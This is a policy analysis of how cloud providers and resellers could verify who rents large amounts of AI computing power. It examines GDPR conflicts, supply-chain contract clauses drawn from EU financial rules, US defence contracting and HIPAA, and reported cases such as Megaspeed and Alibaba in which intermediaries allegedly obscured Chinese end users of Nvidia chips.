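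Legitimate interests might justify disclosure in exceptional circumstances. The reseller would have to weigh its wish to avoid American penalties against the owners' rights. The Board has concluded, in one specific situation, that the individuals' rights came first.

The reseller might rely on Article 49 as its ground for the transfer. That article allows some transfers for legal claims or for important reasons of public interest recognised by EU or national law. The Board reads these exceptions narrowly, as mainly for occasional transfers. One urgent disclosure about a suspected attack might qualify, but a reseller that reported every large training run would find it much harder to call its disclosures occasional.

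A European reseller could therefore have to choose between breaking European law and losing its American supplier. It can reduce this risk before any sale by refusing customers whose ownership it cannot lawfully disclose, or by having the developer send the information directly to the cloud provider. With direct disclosure, the reseller doesn't receive the developer's details, but the provider must verify them.

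### Inspecting a customer's workload

Verification can also require the provider to find out what a customer is doing with the chips. When the customer is training on personal data, this appears to conflict with the provider's duty, as a data processor, to follow the customer's instructions. How much it conflicts depends on what the provider examines.

If a Dutch insurer trains a model on medical claims using an Irish provider's GPUs, the provider can count GPU-hours and measure power without touching the claims. The rule that it may process personal data only on the insurer's instructions therefore does not prevent these checks. Login records and network addresses, however, may identify the insurer's staff. The provider is usually a controller when it uses such records for its own billing and security, so it needs a legal basis but not the insurer's instructions. It is less clear whether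 the provider could reuse them to look for reportable training runs.

If the Irish provider read the claims in the training data to find out what the model was for, it would be using them for a purpose the insurer had not chosen. An American reporting rule would not excuse this. The provider would be a controller for that use and would also have to meet the stricter conditions for health data in Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not include a company's legitimate interests among its permitted grounds.

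The insurer could solve part of the problem by instructing the provider, in the contract, to run certain checks. But the insurer could later withdraw that instruction, so the provider would need the right to suspend the service if it did. Even with the instruction in the contract, an authority could decide that the provider is the controller for the monitoring if the provider designs the checks, requires them of every customer and reports the results for its own compliance. European regulators do not appear to have settled this for workload checks.

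The 2024 draft did not expressly require providers to open customers' files. Providers would have had to describe in their certifications the tools they used to detect reportable training runs, which could have included a system that counted GPU-hours. But they would have been under pressure to look further because the draft's test depended on a model's capabilities. A threshold based on the number of computing operations would conflict less with the GDPR.

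The draft also encouraged less intrusive methods. When deciding whether to exempt a provider from identity checks, Commerce would have considered whether the provider had joined a consortium developing ways to share and analyse data without exposing individuals. The consortium was meant to detect malicious cyber activity, but similar methods might help providers compare large training runs.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with a processor's duties. If a foreign authority asks the Irish provider for the insurer's claims data, the provider must tell the insurer without undue delay and should follow its instructions on how to respond. The only exception is where EU or national law forbids this on important grounds of public interest. An American secrecy order would not qualify, so the provider could not secretly hand over the data of a customer under investigation. The provider is itself the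 controller of the customer's identity file, so it would not need the customer's instructions to disclose it. It would still need a lawful basis, and would have to explain the disclosure to the people named in the file unless an exception applied.

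## Contract clauses that carry a duty through a supply chain

A cloud provider that wants its resellers to identify their customers needs a contract that specifies when the duty applies, who may inspect the records and what happens if a reseller fails to comply. EU financial regulation, American defence contracting and American health privacy law have public rules on these points. These rules, like Article 28 of the GDPR, would have to be reversed for compute resale, but many of their solutions work in either direction.

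### EU financial companies and their computing suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial companies running through computer failures and attacks. It has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 30, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), lists the terms these companies must put in contracts with technology suppliers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) adds detailed rules on sub-contracting.

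Suppose a German bank runs its payment system on a cloud provider's machines, and the provider uses a separate data-centre operator. The strictest terms apply because payments are a "critical or important" function. The bank's contract for a staff training website would need only the basic terms.

Before signing, the bank must decide whether the provider may sub-contract the service. If it allows this, it must confirm that the provider can identify and assess its sub-contractors. Each sub-contractor must give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as the provider does, and the bank must check for obstacles to using those rights. The bank may use the provider's assessment of a sub-contractor, but it keeps final responsibility.

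The provider must tell the bank about any material change in its sub-contracting and wait for a reasonable notice period to end before making it. The provider can go ahead if the bank approves or does not reply, whereas under the GDPR's specific authorisation silence counts as refusal. The contract may let the bank terminate if the provider makes the change despite an objection, makes it before the notice period ends without approval, or sub-contracts a service that the contract does not allow it to sub-contract.

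Article 30 gives the bank "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", but the bank and the provider may agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients. It does not specify how many hours the provider has to report incidents. The provider must help the bank deal with incidents, either free or at a price fixed in advance, and must report developments that could seriously affect the service.

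The Commission expects banks to identify the whole chain of sub-contractors behind a critical function, but to concentrate on those whose failure would disrupt that function. Jones Day's *Uniform Standards for ICT Subcontracting in EU Financial Sector* (2025) notes that the Commission dropped Article 5 of the final draft, which had set further conditions for monitoring the chain. A bank must still identify these sub-contractors, but has more freedom in how closely it monitors those further down the chain.

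### The American defence clause

The US Department of Defense uses contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 to protect sensitive but unclassified information. The clause generally requires contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal list of security requirements, on their own systems that hold this information. The version in force in July 2026 is in the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

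A contractor must include the clause, "without alteration, except to identify the parties", in any subcontract that involves the protected information or support that the military has designated as operationally critical. The copied clause contains this same requirement, so it can reach any number of tiers. Nobody in the chain can negotiate weaker terms, but a small machine shop must meet the same terms as an aircraft manufacturer.

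The clause gives neither the Pentagon nor the main contractor a right to approve each subcontractor, though other procurement rules may. It also has no termination provision, so the parties rely on the rest of the contract for termination rights.

A subcontractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it directly to the Pentagon within 72 hours. It gives the company above it only the report number. It must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, on request, give the Pentagon access for a forensic investigation. The government therefore gets the details without making the subcontractor reveal them to a customer that may also be a competitor.

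Compute resellers could use a similar system to protect their customer lists. A reseller would report a suspicious developer to the government and give the cloud provider the report number. The provider would also need the account number to know which machines to switch off.

The clause treats outside cloud companies differently. A contractor that stores protected information with one must "require and ensure" that the company meets the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate, a federal security standard for cloud services, and complies with the clause's duties on security incidents. The 2024 US proposal used the same demanding word, "ensure", for foreign resellers.

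### Certification of defence contractors

Contractors had long assessed their own compliance with NIST SP 800-171, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was supposed to add independent checks. Its first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second, due a year later, would have required many contractors and subcontractors to hire accredited assessors.

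The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, mainly because of the cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimates of $593,800 per outside certification for a small business and about $388,600 for self-assessment. By these estimates, most of the expense would remain without an outside assessor. Costs appear to vary widely, since the head of a five-person company told Congress in November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for an assessment, including preparation and repairs.

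A memo of 3 September made the suspension of CMMC Phase 2 binding on contracting officers, who must remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts and new solicitations, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* stresses that the duties to protect information, report incidents and bind subcontractors continue.

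A Pentagon task force has since proposed short- and medium-term changes, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October. The pause was still in place when Congress held a hearing on 18 November. For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led ones.

### Health information and direct liability

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to American hospitals, doctors, health insurers and similar organisations. A company that handles patient information for one of them is a "business associate". Rules published in January 2013 extended that status to subcontractors, so a data-storage company two or three contracts away from the hospital is a business associate too.

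The hospital signs a contract with its direct supplier, which must bind its own subcontractor to the same restrictions, and so on down the chain. The hospital does not need a contract with the subcontractors, and the rules do not give it a right to approve them.

The Department of Health and Human Services can penalise a subcontractor directly for misusing patient information, neglecting security or failing to bind its own subcontractors by contract. A subcontractor has these duties because it handles the information, even if it has not signed a contract. The department's 2016 guidance applies them even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key.

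A verification law modelled on HIPAA would bind anyone who resold enough computing power, whether or not the cloud provider had drafted its contract properly. This is its main advantage over the defence clause. If a defence contractor forgets to copy that clause into a subcontract, the subcontractor may have no such duty. A verification law would still be difficult to enforce abroad.

HIPAA is weaker on audits and on how quickly breaches are reported. Suppliers must open their records to the department, but a hospital that wants to inspect a supplier has to negotiate that right. Each company must report a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. If a subcontractor, its customer and the hospital each took the maximum, patients could wait 180 days to be told. The period is shorter if a supplier acts as the hospital's agent, because the hospital is then treated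 as knowing what the supplier knows.

The contract must let the hospital end it if the supplier violates an important term. A company that knows of a pattern of serious violations by the next company down the chain must try to stop them and, if that fails, end the contract where feasible.

| | EU financial rules | US defence clause | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Service supports a critical or important function | Work involves protected information or operationally critical support | Company handles patient information for another |
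| Consent to a new sub-contractor | Bank can object during a notice period | None in the clause | None in the rules |
| Audit | Bank and supervisors can inspect sub-contractors | Pentagon gets forensic access after an incident | Government can inspect; customers must negotiate the right |
| Incident notice | No fixed number of hours | 72 hours, directly to the Pentagon | Up to 60 days at each step |
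| Termination | Bank can leave after unauthorised changes | Under the contract's general terms | Contract must allow it for serious violations |
| Depth | Whole chain behind the function, with most attention to key suppliers | Every tier that meets the trigger | Every tier that handles the information |

### Whether subcontractors comply

The evidence on compliance is patchy. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the defence contractors it examined, a small and non-random group, did not consistently apply required protections such as multifactor authentication and strong passwords. This shows that signing the clause was not enough to ensure compliance, but the sample cannot provide a failure rate for the industry.

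Health regulators have better data, though it is old. In 2016 and 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services audited documents from 166 health organisations and 41 business associates. Only 17 percent of the business associates substantially met their duty to analyse risks to electronic patient records, compared with 14 percent of the health organisations. The business associates therefore did no worse than the companies supposed to hold them to account. The department sampled direct suppliers that the health organisations had named, so the results are of little use for judging companies further down the supply chain.

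Enforcement cases show in more detail how a clause fails. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a settlement announced on 3 November 2026 with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that the companies claimed payment under contracts and subcontracts while knowing they did not meet the security requirements. From February 2023 to October 2024, they allegedly stored protected information with an outside cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard.

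The companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The government did not identify a data breach. It based the case on the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for public money. A cloud provider that rents GPUs to a reseller usually isn't claiming public money, so a verification law would need its own penalties.

Subcontractors' duties can also outlast the government requirement behind them. In the summer of 2026, Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, surveyed defence contractors about the suspension. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that only 23.3 percent of main contractors were relaxing the certification requirement for subcontractors, while 39.5 percent were undecided. Among subcontractors, 10.6 percent had heard that their customers were pausing the requirement and 76.6 percent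 had heard nothing.

MeriTalk gives no sample size. The percentages would fit as few as 43 main contractors and 47 subcontractors, in which case the 76.6 percent figure could be off by about 12 points even if the sample were random. Redspin also has an interest in finding demand for certification. Still, the answers suggest that a change in the law can take a long time to pass down a chain of contracts.

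Small suppliers may leave the market instead of complying. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Allison Giddens, co-owner of a Georgia manufacturer, told Congress that officials mark too much information as sensitive. She said this makes it hard to hire specialists such as heat-treatment shops, because the security rules cover the drawings they need, and removing the sensitive parts would make the drawings useless. A compute clause that required full checks on every customer could similarly drive out small resellers without revealing much about large training runs.

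### What cloud companies already require

Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, as published in 2025, makes a customer responsible for what its end users do. If the customer learns that an end user has caused a violation, it must suspend that user's access. The customer also promises that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is under sanctions. The agreement does not generally require the customer to tell Amazon who its end users are, though Amazon's separate contracts with authorised resellers may require this.

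Microsoft's reseller program, as it stood in 2025, gives the company more contact with the final customer. A reseller must have each customer accept Microsoft's own agreement. If the reseller confirms acceptance on the customer's behalf, it must give Microsoft the name and email address of the person who accepted. Microsoft therefore has a direct contract with the customer even though the reseller makes the sale and sends the bill.

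These details would help an investigator find a customer, but they do not establish who owns it or what it will train. If the customer rents the capacity to someone else, Microsoft has a contract only with that customer.

Smaller providers also publish terms for regulated customers. The *DORA Addendum* from BIT, a Dutch hosting company, defines DORA to include related rules "as amended, supplemented or replaced from time to time", so the contract can cover later rules without a new signature. Similar wording would be useful in a compute clause because American export rules change often. But a reseller may refuse to promise compliance with future rules, so the clause could let it end the contract if a change greatly increased its costs.

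### An illustrative compute clause

A cloud provider could put terms like these in its contract with a reseller:

1. The reseller must fully check any customer that will have access to more than 6,000,000 aggregate TPP at once, or use more than 700,000 H100-hours in twelve months. It must count companies under common control together and include capacity from its other suppliers.
2. Before giving access, it must establish the customer's legal name, beneficial owners and ultimate parent, the parent's headquarters, the purpose of the computing and anyone else it is for. It must confirm the company details from a source the customer does not control.
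3. It must send a one-page summary to the provider's compliance staff, who may not share it with sales staff. It must keep the full file for two years after the rental ends and leave an encrypted copy with an independent custodian.
4. The provider or its auditor may read any file within two working days of asking. Each year it must read every file for customers above 7 million H100-hours, and 20 others chosen at random.
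5. The reseller must show files to authorities that have a legal right to them. Before the rental, it must disclose any law that could prevent it from showing a file to the provider or to those authorities.
6. The customer must give ten working days' notice of a change in its parent, controlling owners or purpose. If it learns of the change later than that, it has two working days. The reseller must then repeat the check.
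7. The customer may sublet capacity only if it notifies the provider first and binds the new user to the same terms. Every contract in the chain must let the provider enforce these terms directly.
8. Each customer must have a separate account. The provider may suspend the account if information is missing, false or out of date, and must allow 24 hours for saving work unless the law forbids it.
9. The reseller must reimburse the provider for losses caused by a failed check, and deposit 5 percent of the rental price as security.

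The speed limit in the first term is half the threshold in the 2026 export rule, or about 379 H100s. This leaves some room for a customer to grow before anyone needs a licence. The limit on chip-hours covers customers who use fewer chips for longer. A developer with 378 H100s would reach it after 77 days, having performed about 10^24 operations under the report's earlier assumptions. At $2 per chip-hour, it would have spent $1.4 million, so a full check would add little to its costs.

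The limit of 7 million H100-hours in the fourth term corresponds to about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act. Few customers are that large, so the provider can read all their files.

The duty to report ownership changes is adapted from a Pentagon proposal of 7 May 2026. According to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, subcontractors at any tier with contracts above $5 million would have to file information about foreign owners in a government system, keep it current, and have an "eligible" status to win or extend work. The proposal generally exempts commercial services, so it would not cover most ordinary cloud rentals. A similar system for compute customers would let a reseller look up a developer's status without collecting its owners' documents.

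### The clause in the running example

The developer in the export-rule example wants 10,000 H100s in Japan, with a combined speed 26 times the clause's limit, so the Singapore reseller must do a full check. If the reseller finds the developer's Chinese parent in a company register, the American cloud provider receives the reseller's summary before the developer can log in. The provider can then refuse the order or arrange for a licence application.

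The Japanese operator is not a party to the reseller's contract, so the cloud provider's contract with the operator needs a matching promise to pass on the facts that affect a licence. Otherwise the reseller could meet all its obligations and the operator could still be uninformed. The operator must pass down any notice it received with the chips under section 744.24.

If the developer conceals its parent company and the provider finds out on day 30, the provider can suspend the account even without a contract with the developer, because it controls the machines. Separate accounts keep the reseller's other customers online. But by day 30 the developer has had access for a third of its rental and may have saved a partly trained model elsewhere.

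The provider may also want the developer to answer questions or pay compensation. Since 1999, English law has allowed a company to enforce a contract it did not sign if the contract expressly gives it that right. The seventh term requires such a provision, but if the reseller left it out, the provider could claim only against the reseller. Microsoft's approach is safer because the customer has to accept the supplier's own agreement before getting access. If the customer gave a false name, the provider would still have to find the real customer.

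A reseller's insolvency causes problems with both money and records. The 5 percent deposit is $2.16 million, whereas the maximum penalty for this rental under the 2024 proposal would have been $86.4 million. Even a solvent reseller might struggle to pay the rest. A larger deposit would help but would exclude small resellers. Insurers may refuse to cover penalties.

The custodian's copy protects the records if the reseller's staff leave and its servers go offline. The provider needs the right to get that copy without the reseller's cooperation. The provider should also base any suspension on missing information rather than on the reseller's insolvency, because insolvency laws often restrict clauses that end a contract just because one party becomes insolvent.

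Foreign secrecy law may prevent the reseller from complying with the clause. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A reseller based in Shanghai that stores its files there might be unable to keep its promise to show them to American authorities. Moving the files to Singapore beforehand could also need approval.

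The fifth term does not override such a law, but it requires the reseller to raise the problem while the provider can still decline the sale or deal directly with the developer. If the law changes during a rental, the provider must either keep serving a customer it can't verify or cut off that customer, who may have done nothing wrong.

The provider also has to use its audit right. Suppose a reseller has 200 customers below the 7 million mark that need full checks, and ten of them gave false papers. If the auditor reads 20 files at random and recognises every forgery, it has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one. With five files, the chance is 23 percent. The provider has a commercial reason not to audit, since it could lose a large customer each time it finds a forgery.

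That is why the fourth term makes a minimum number of checks compulsory. But the reseller is unlikely to sue a provider for auditing it too little, so someone outside the contract needs to enforce the minimum. A regulator could require the provider to report how many files it read and what it found. The regulator could then inspect some of the same files.

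## Cases in which intermediaries obscured the end user

Chinese companies have used restricted Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres through chains of intermediaries much like the one in the running example. Coverage of these cases often confuses renting the chips where they are, which was generally lawful until the US export rule of November 2026, with shipping them on to China without a licence, which was already illegal. The same servers could be involved in both, but checking the customer's identity does much more to control renting than shipping.

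### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, installs its own servers in rented data-centre space. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in November 2023 after telling Nvidia that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was an anchor customer, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026) cites a New York Times estimate that Megaspeed bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026.

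People familiar with the business described the arrangement to the New York Times, according to Lowyat.NET's summary, *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*. Alibaba would commit to renting capacity, and Megaspeed would use that commitment to raise money for the chips. Megaspeed would then place the chips with data-centre operators such as Malaysia's YTL, and Alibaba and its customers would log in remotely.

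Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies, according to an unnamed source in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. In return, Apex took some of their assets as security, and corporate filings record its claim on Speedmatrix. The source said such prepayments are common in the industry. A supplier or landlord that searched the filings after the claim was recorded could have found Alibaba's subsidiary.

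All three companies deny wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. YTL's power company calls the allegations about its data centres "speculative and unsubstantiated" and says it supplies space, electricity, cooling and connectivity, but not computing.

If the reports are right, Megaspeed and its investors knew about Alibaba's role, and Nvidia had heard Alibaba's name in 2023. YTL may have known less, because its tenant owned the machines. But the intelligence firm Infrawatch found that computer systems connected to YTL's network at the site carried Alibaba's name. That doesn't prove who used the GPUs, though it would have given YTL a good reason to ask its tenant.

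No US rule then expressly required Megaspeed or YTL to identify the people using the chips. It is less clear whether Megaspeed bought the chips "for" Alibaba, which could have made a licence necessary under section 744.23. Three people told the New York Times that Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer, but that is not enough to establish this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's 50 percent test applies to each data centre, not to Megaspeed's total sales.

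### The alleged shipments to China

The Wall Street Journal also reported that some of Megaspeed's servers went from Malaysia to a technology company in Shanghai, in violation of US export controls. Megaspeed denies making illicit transfers. To test the allegation, investigators need to know where the servers are. Speedmatrix should know this, and its landlords could partly observe it.

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) gave a timeline of the US investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to it. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.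 The departments announced no charges in the statement.

Six days later, Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. They now need a licence for any item subject to US export rules, and the bureau will presume that it should refuse applications. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that a diversion occurred. The smuggling claim therefore remains an allegation. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said it would seek all legal avenues to protect its rights.

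In December 2025 Megaspeed said that reviews by the US bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers (The Business Times, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). The ministry replied in November 2026 that it had never cleared the company and that its visits were routine (The Business Times, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to re-export high-performance American chips. Malaysian officials are now working with customs to find out whether any of Speedmatrix's chips left the country.

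Singapore police are investigating whether servers were sent on from Malaysia, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs. The count could be strong evidence for or against diversion if the firm matches serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records and lets investigators check the result.

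Blocking one company may leave its affiliates free to buy. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The joint statement does not mention any such permission.

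Affiliates can also be hard to identify. The Standard's *Megaspeed* reports that MSFusion, one of the seven listed companies, shares a director with Megaspeed and a registered address with Speedmatrix. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with the Megaspeed group. A check of shareholdings alone might have missed these links.

A US rule would automatically extend restrictions to companies that are at least half-owned by listed ones, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended it through 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, the bureau has to name each affiliate it wants to restrict.

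### Other rentals in Malaysia

In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese AI developer travelled to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers, according to *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. The developer had first rented through a Singapore subsidiary and later through a Malaysian one. If each server held eight H100s, the rental came to about 2,400 GPUs and 38 million TPP, roughly three times the threshold in the 2026 rule.

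The data centre knew who its customer was, because the two companies had discussed which subsidiary should sign. A chip supplier that saw only the local subsidiary's name would not have known, and no American rule then clearly required the data centre to pass the information on. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned US companies to take steps to stop customers using their chips to train Chinese AI models, but this guidance was for suppliers and came after the engineers' trip.

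A larger rental is planned for A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027. Swanson, Krolik and Mozur reported in *Nvidia row* that its operator, the Singapore company Bitdeer, would fill it with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers for a Chinese technology company. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule* identifies the customer as Tencent, citing the New York Times' source.

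Swanson and colleagues described the plan as legal in an article that appeared four days before the new export rule took effect. Nobody had deceived Bitdeer about the end user. If the plan goes ahead, it would now need a licence, because that much hardware would far exceed the threshold.

### Buyers accused of lying to suppliers

In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged Li Ming and others with fraud over servers containing Nvidia chips. They allege that Li told the American supplier the servers were for his Singapore company, but that the servers went to Malaysia and then to an unidentified third destination. The case is still in court, and his lawyers declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper's sources say Li was deeply involved in Megaspeed's business, but the charges do not name Megaspeed.

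If the allegation is true, the buyer knew who the end user was and lied about it. Export law already required the supplier to respond to warning signs, and Singapore's fraud law forbade the lie. Another signed promise from the buyer would have added little. The supplier would have needed independent evidence, such as a lease for data-centre space large enough for the servers, or an inspection after delivery.

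Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports of Nvidia chips, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) reports unproven charges that the owner of a California technology company smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China. Both cases concern the export of hardware, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone checks remote users.

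### Measures that could have exposed the user

A flow-down clause, direct regulation of the intermediary and reports to an authority would have had different effects in these cases:

| Case | Flow-down clause | Direct regulation | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's reported rental from Megaspeed | Could have made Megaspeed name Alibaba to landlords as well as Nvidia | Could have required a licence for the rental | Would have given officials the name before the chips were in use |
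| Alleged shipments from Malaysia to Shanghai | Useful only with a right to count the machines | Existing law already required a licence | Regular lists of serial numbers could have revealed missing chips |
| Chinese developer's 300 servers | Yes, if it asked for the ultimate parent | Yes, if the data centre had to check the parent | Yes, because the data centre knew the customer |
| Singapore fraud case | Unlikely if the buyer was willing to lie | The alleged lie was already a crime | Possible, if customs agencies had compared their records |

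A contract clause alone would have changed little in the Alibaba case. Nvidia had reportedly heard the customer's name and could lawfully have concluded that the rental was allowed. At the time, no clear rule covered rented computing, and no official had to decide whether the rental could go ahead. The 2026 rule fills both gaps for large rentals.

YTL says the new rule will not affect its business because the rule targets companies that import GPUs or provide computing. That is plausible for a landlord with no control over who logs in, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also counts data-centre operators among those that may need a licence. Malaysia's government has advised data centres to cut their links with the listed companies.

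Reports could draw on information that lenders already receive. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts of Malaysian capacity from Megaspeed to another cloud provider, according to Bloomberg. That is enough to power about 49,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Lenders want to know who will occupy a building because the rent repays the loan, and an export-control agency could ask for the same details.

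The agencies would also have to share what they learn. Singapore complained in November 2026 that it had received only "limited" American help with its investigation of AI chip deals, despite repeated requests. Malaysia says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a report filed there might never reach the American officials who need it.

### Penalties on suppliers

No chip supplier appears to have paid a penalty because a compute reseller or data centre concealed its user. The joint statement on Megaspeed claims an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration, but mentions no penalty of this kind.

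The closest recent case concerns software and equipment for designing chips. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold to a customer whose name was an alias for a blacklisted military university, and employees of the subsidiary knew of the connection. Because Cadence was penalized for what its own subsidiary knew and did, the case offers little guidance on suppliers deceived by independent resellers.

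Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked publicly whether Nvidia knew its client and made a robust effort to avoid selling to "pass-through shell companies". Nvidia says it recently formed an export control committee. Investigators' interest in indirect sales may change suppliers' behaviour even without a fine. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) predicts that suppliers will ask distributors and resellers for more documents about end users and want them faster.

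### Nvidia's reported 51 percent instruction

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, which carries AFP reporting, adds that the newspaper had five sources and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* says that sales staff and regional managers had been passing on the instruction orally since the summer.

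The instruction reportedly applies worldwide but only to future contracts, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that Nvidia does not appear to have put it in writing. The technology publication The Information described it as non-binding guidance, according to World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半*. There is good evidence that Nvidia gave some such instruction, but its exact terms are uncertain without a document or confirmation from the company.

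The terms matter because the reports differ on what Nvidia wants operators to measure. TechRadar refers to revenue and AFP to services. If Chinese customers used 40 percent of a data centre's GPUs but paid twice as much per hour as everyone else, they would account for 57 percent of its revenue. The operator would then fail a revenue test but pass a capacity test.

Either test is a poor substitute for the export rule's threshold. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia, although those chips have about 65 times the capacity at which a licence is required. The instruction also works only if operators look past their direct customers. An operator that counted Speedmatrix as a Malaysian customer would record no Chinese business, even if Chinese companies were using the machines.

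Nvidia can enforce such a condition without going to court, because an operator that ignores it may get no more chips. Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

### The risk of driving customers elsewhere

Nvidia argues that restrictions can weaken the American position. It told AFP that if the world's clouds rely on foreign-made chips, foreign companies will also build the models and applications that run on them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but it does have sales at risk. Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts Nvidia's revenue in China at $12.4 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7 percent of its total.

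Some of Nvidia's revenue comes indirectly from Chinese customers. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if the company's shares fall, estimated that more than 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the previous year was linked to China. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said that Chinese demand accounts for the huge scale of South-East Asia's data centres. A Singapore cloud company complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

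Supporters of strict checks reply that export controls achieve little if a restricted company can use the same chips through an intermediary. The bureau now takes this view and, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), treats remote access as a form of diversion that can raise the same concerns as shipping chips to China. The reported Alibaba rental supports the argument, since billions of dollars' worth of chips may have served a company that could not buy them directly.

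Prices suggest that Chinese customers can't yet easily replace American chips. TechRadar reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 processors sells for about $600,000 internationally, but one reportedly sold in China in October 2026 for about $2.8 million. Few buyers would pay more than four times the usual price if a Chinese-made chip did the same job as cheaply. This is a single reported sale, though, and the price gap could shrink as Chinese chips improve.

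Under the 2024 proposal, a customer could have avoided the checks by switching from an American cloud provider to a foreign one that owned the same Nvidia chips. The 2026 rule applies to the chips, so that customer would have to find a provider that used different hardware. This makes the checks harder to avoid today but gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop alternatives.

There is least evidence about lawful customers. The cloud companies have reportedly complained about losing Chinese business, which is largely what the new controls are meant to reduce. A Brazilian or Indonesian developer might also leave because it does not want to disclose its owners or wait for a check, and that would be a real loss. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, though limiting full checks to very large rentals should make it rarer.
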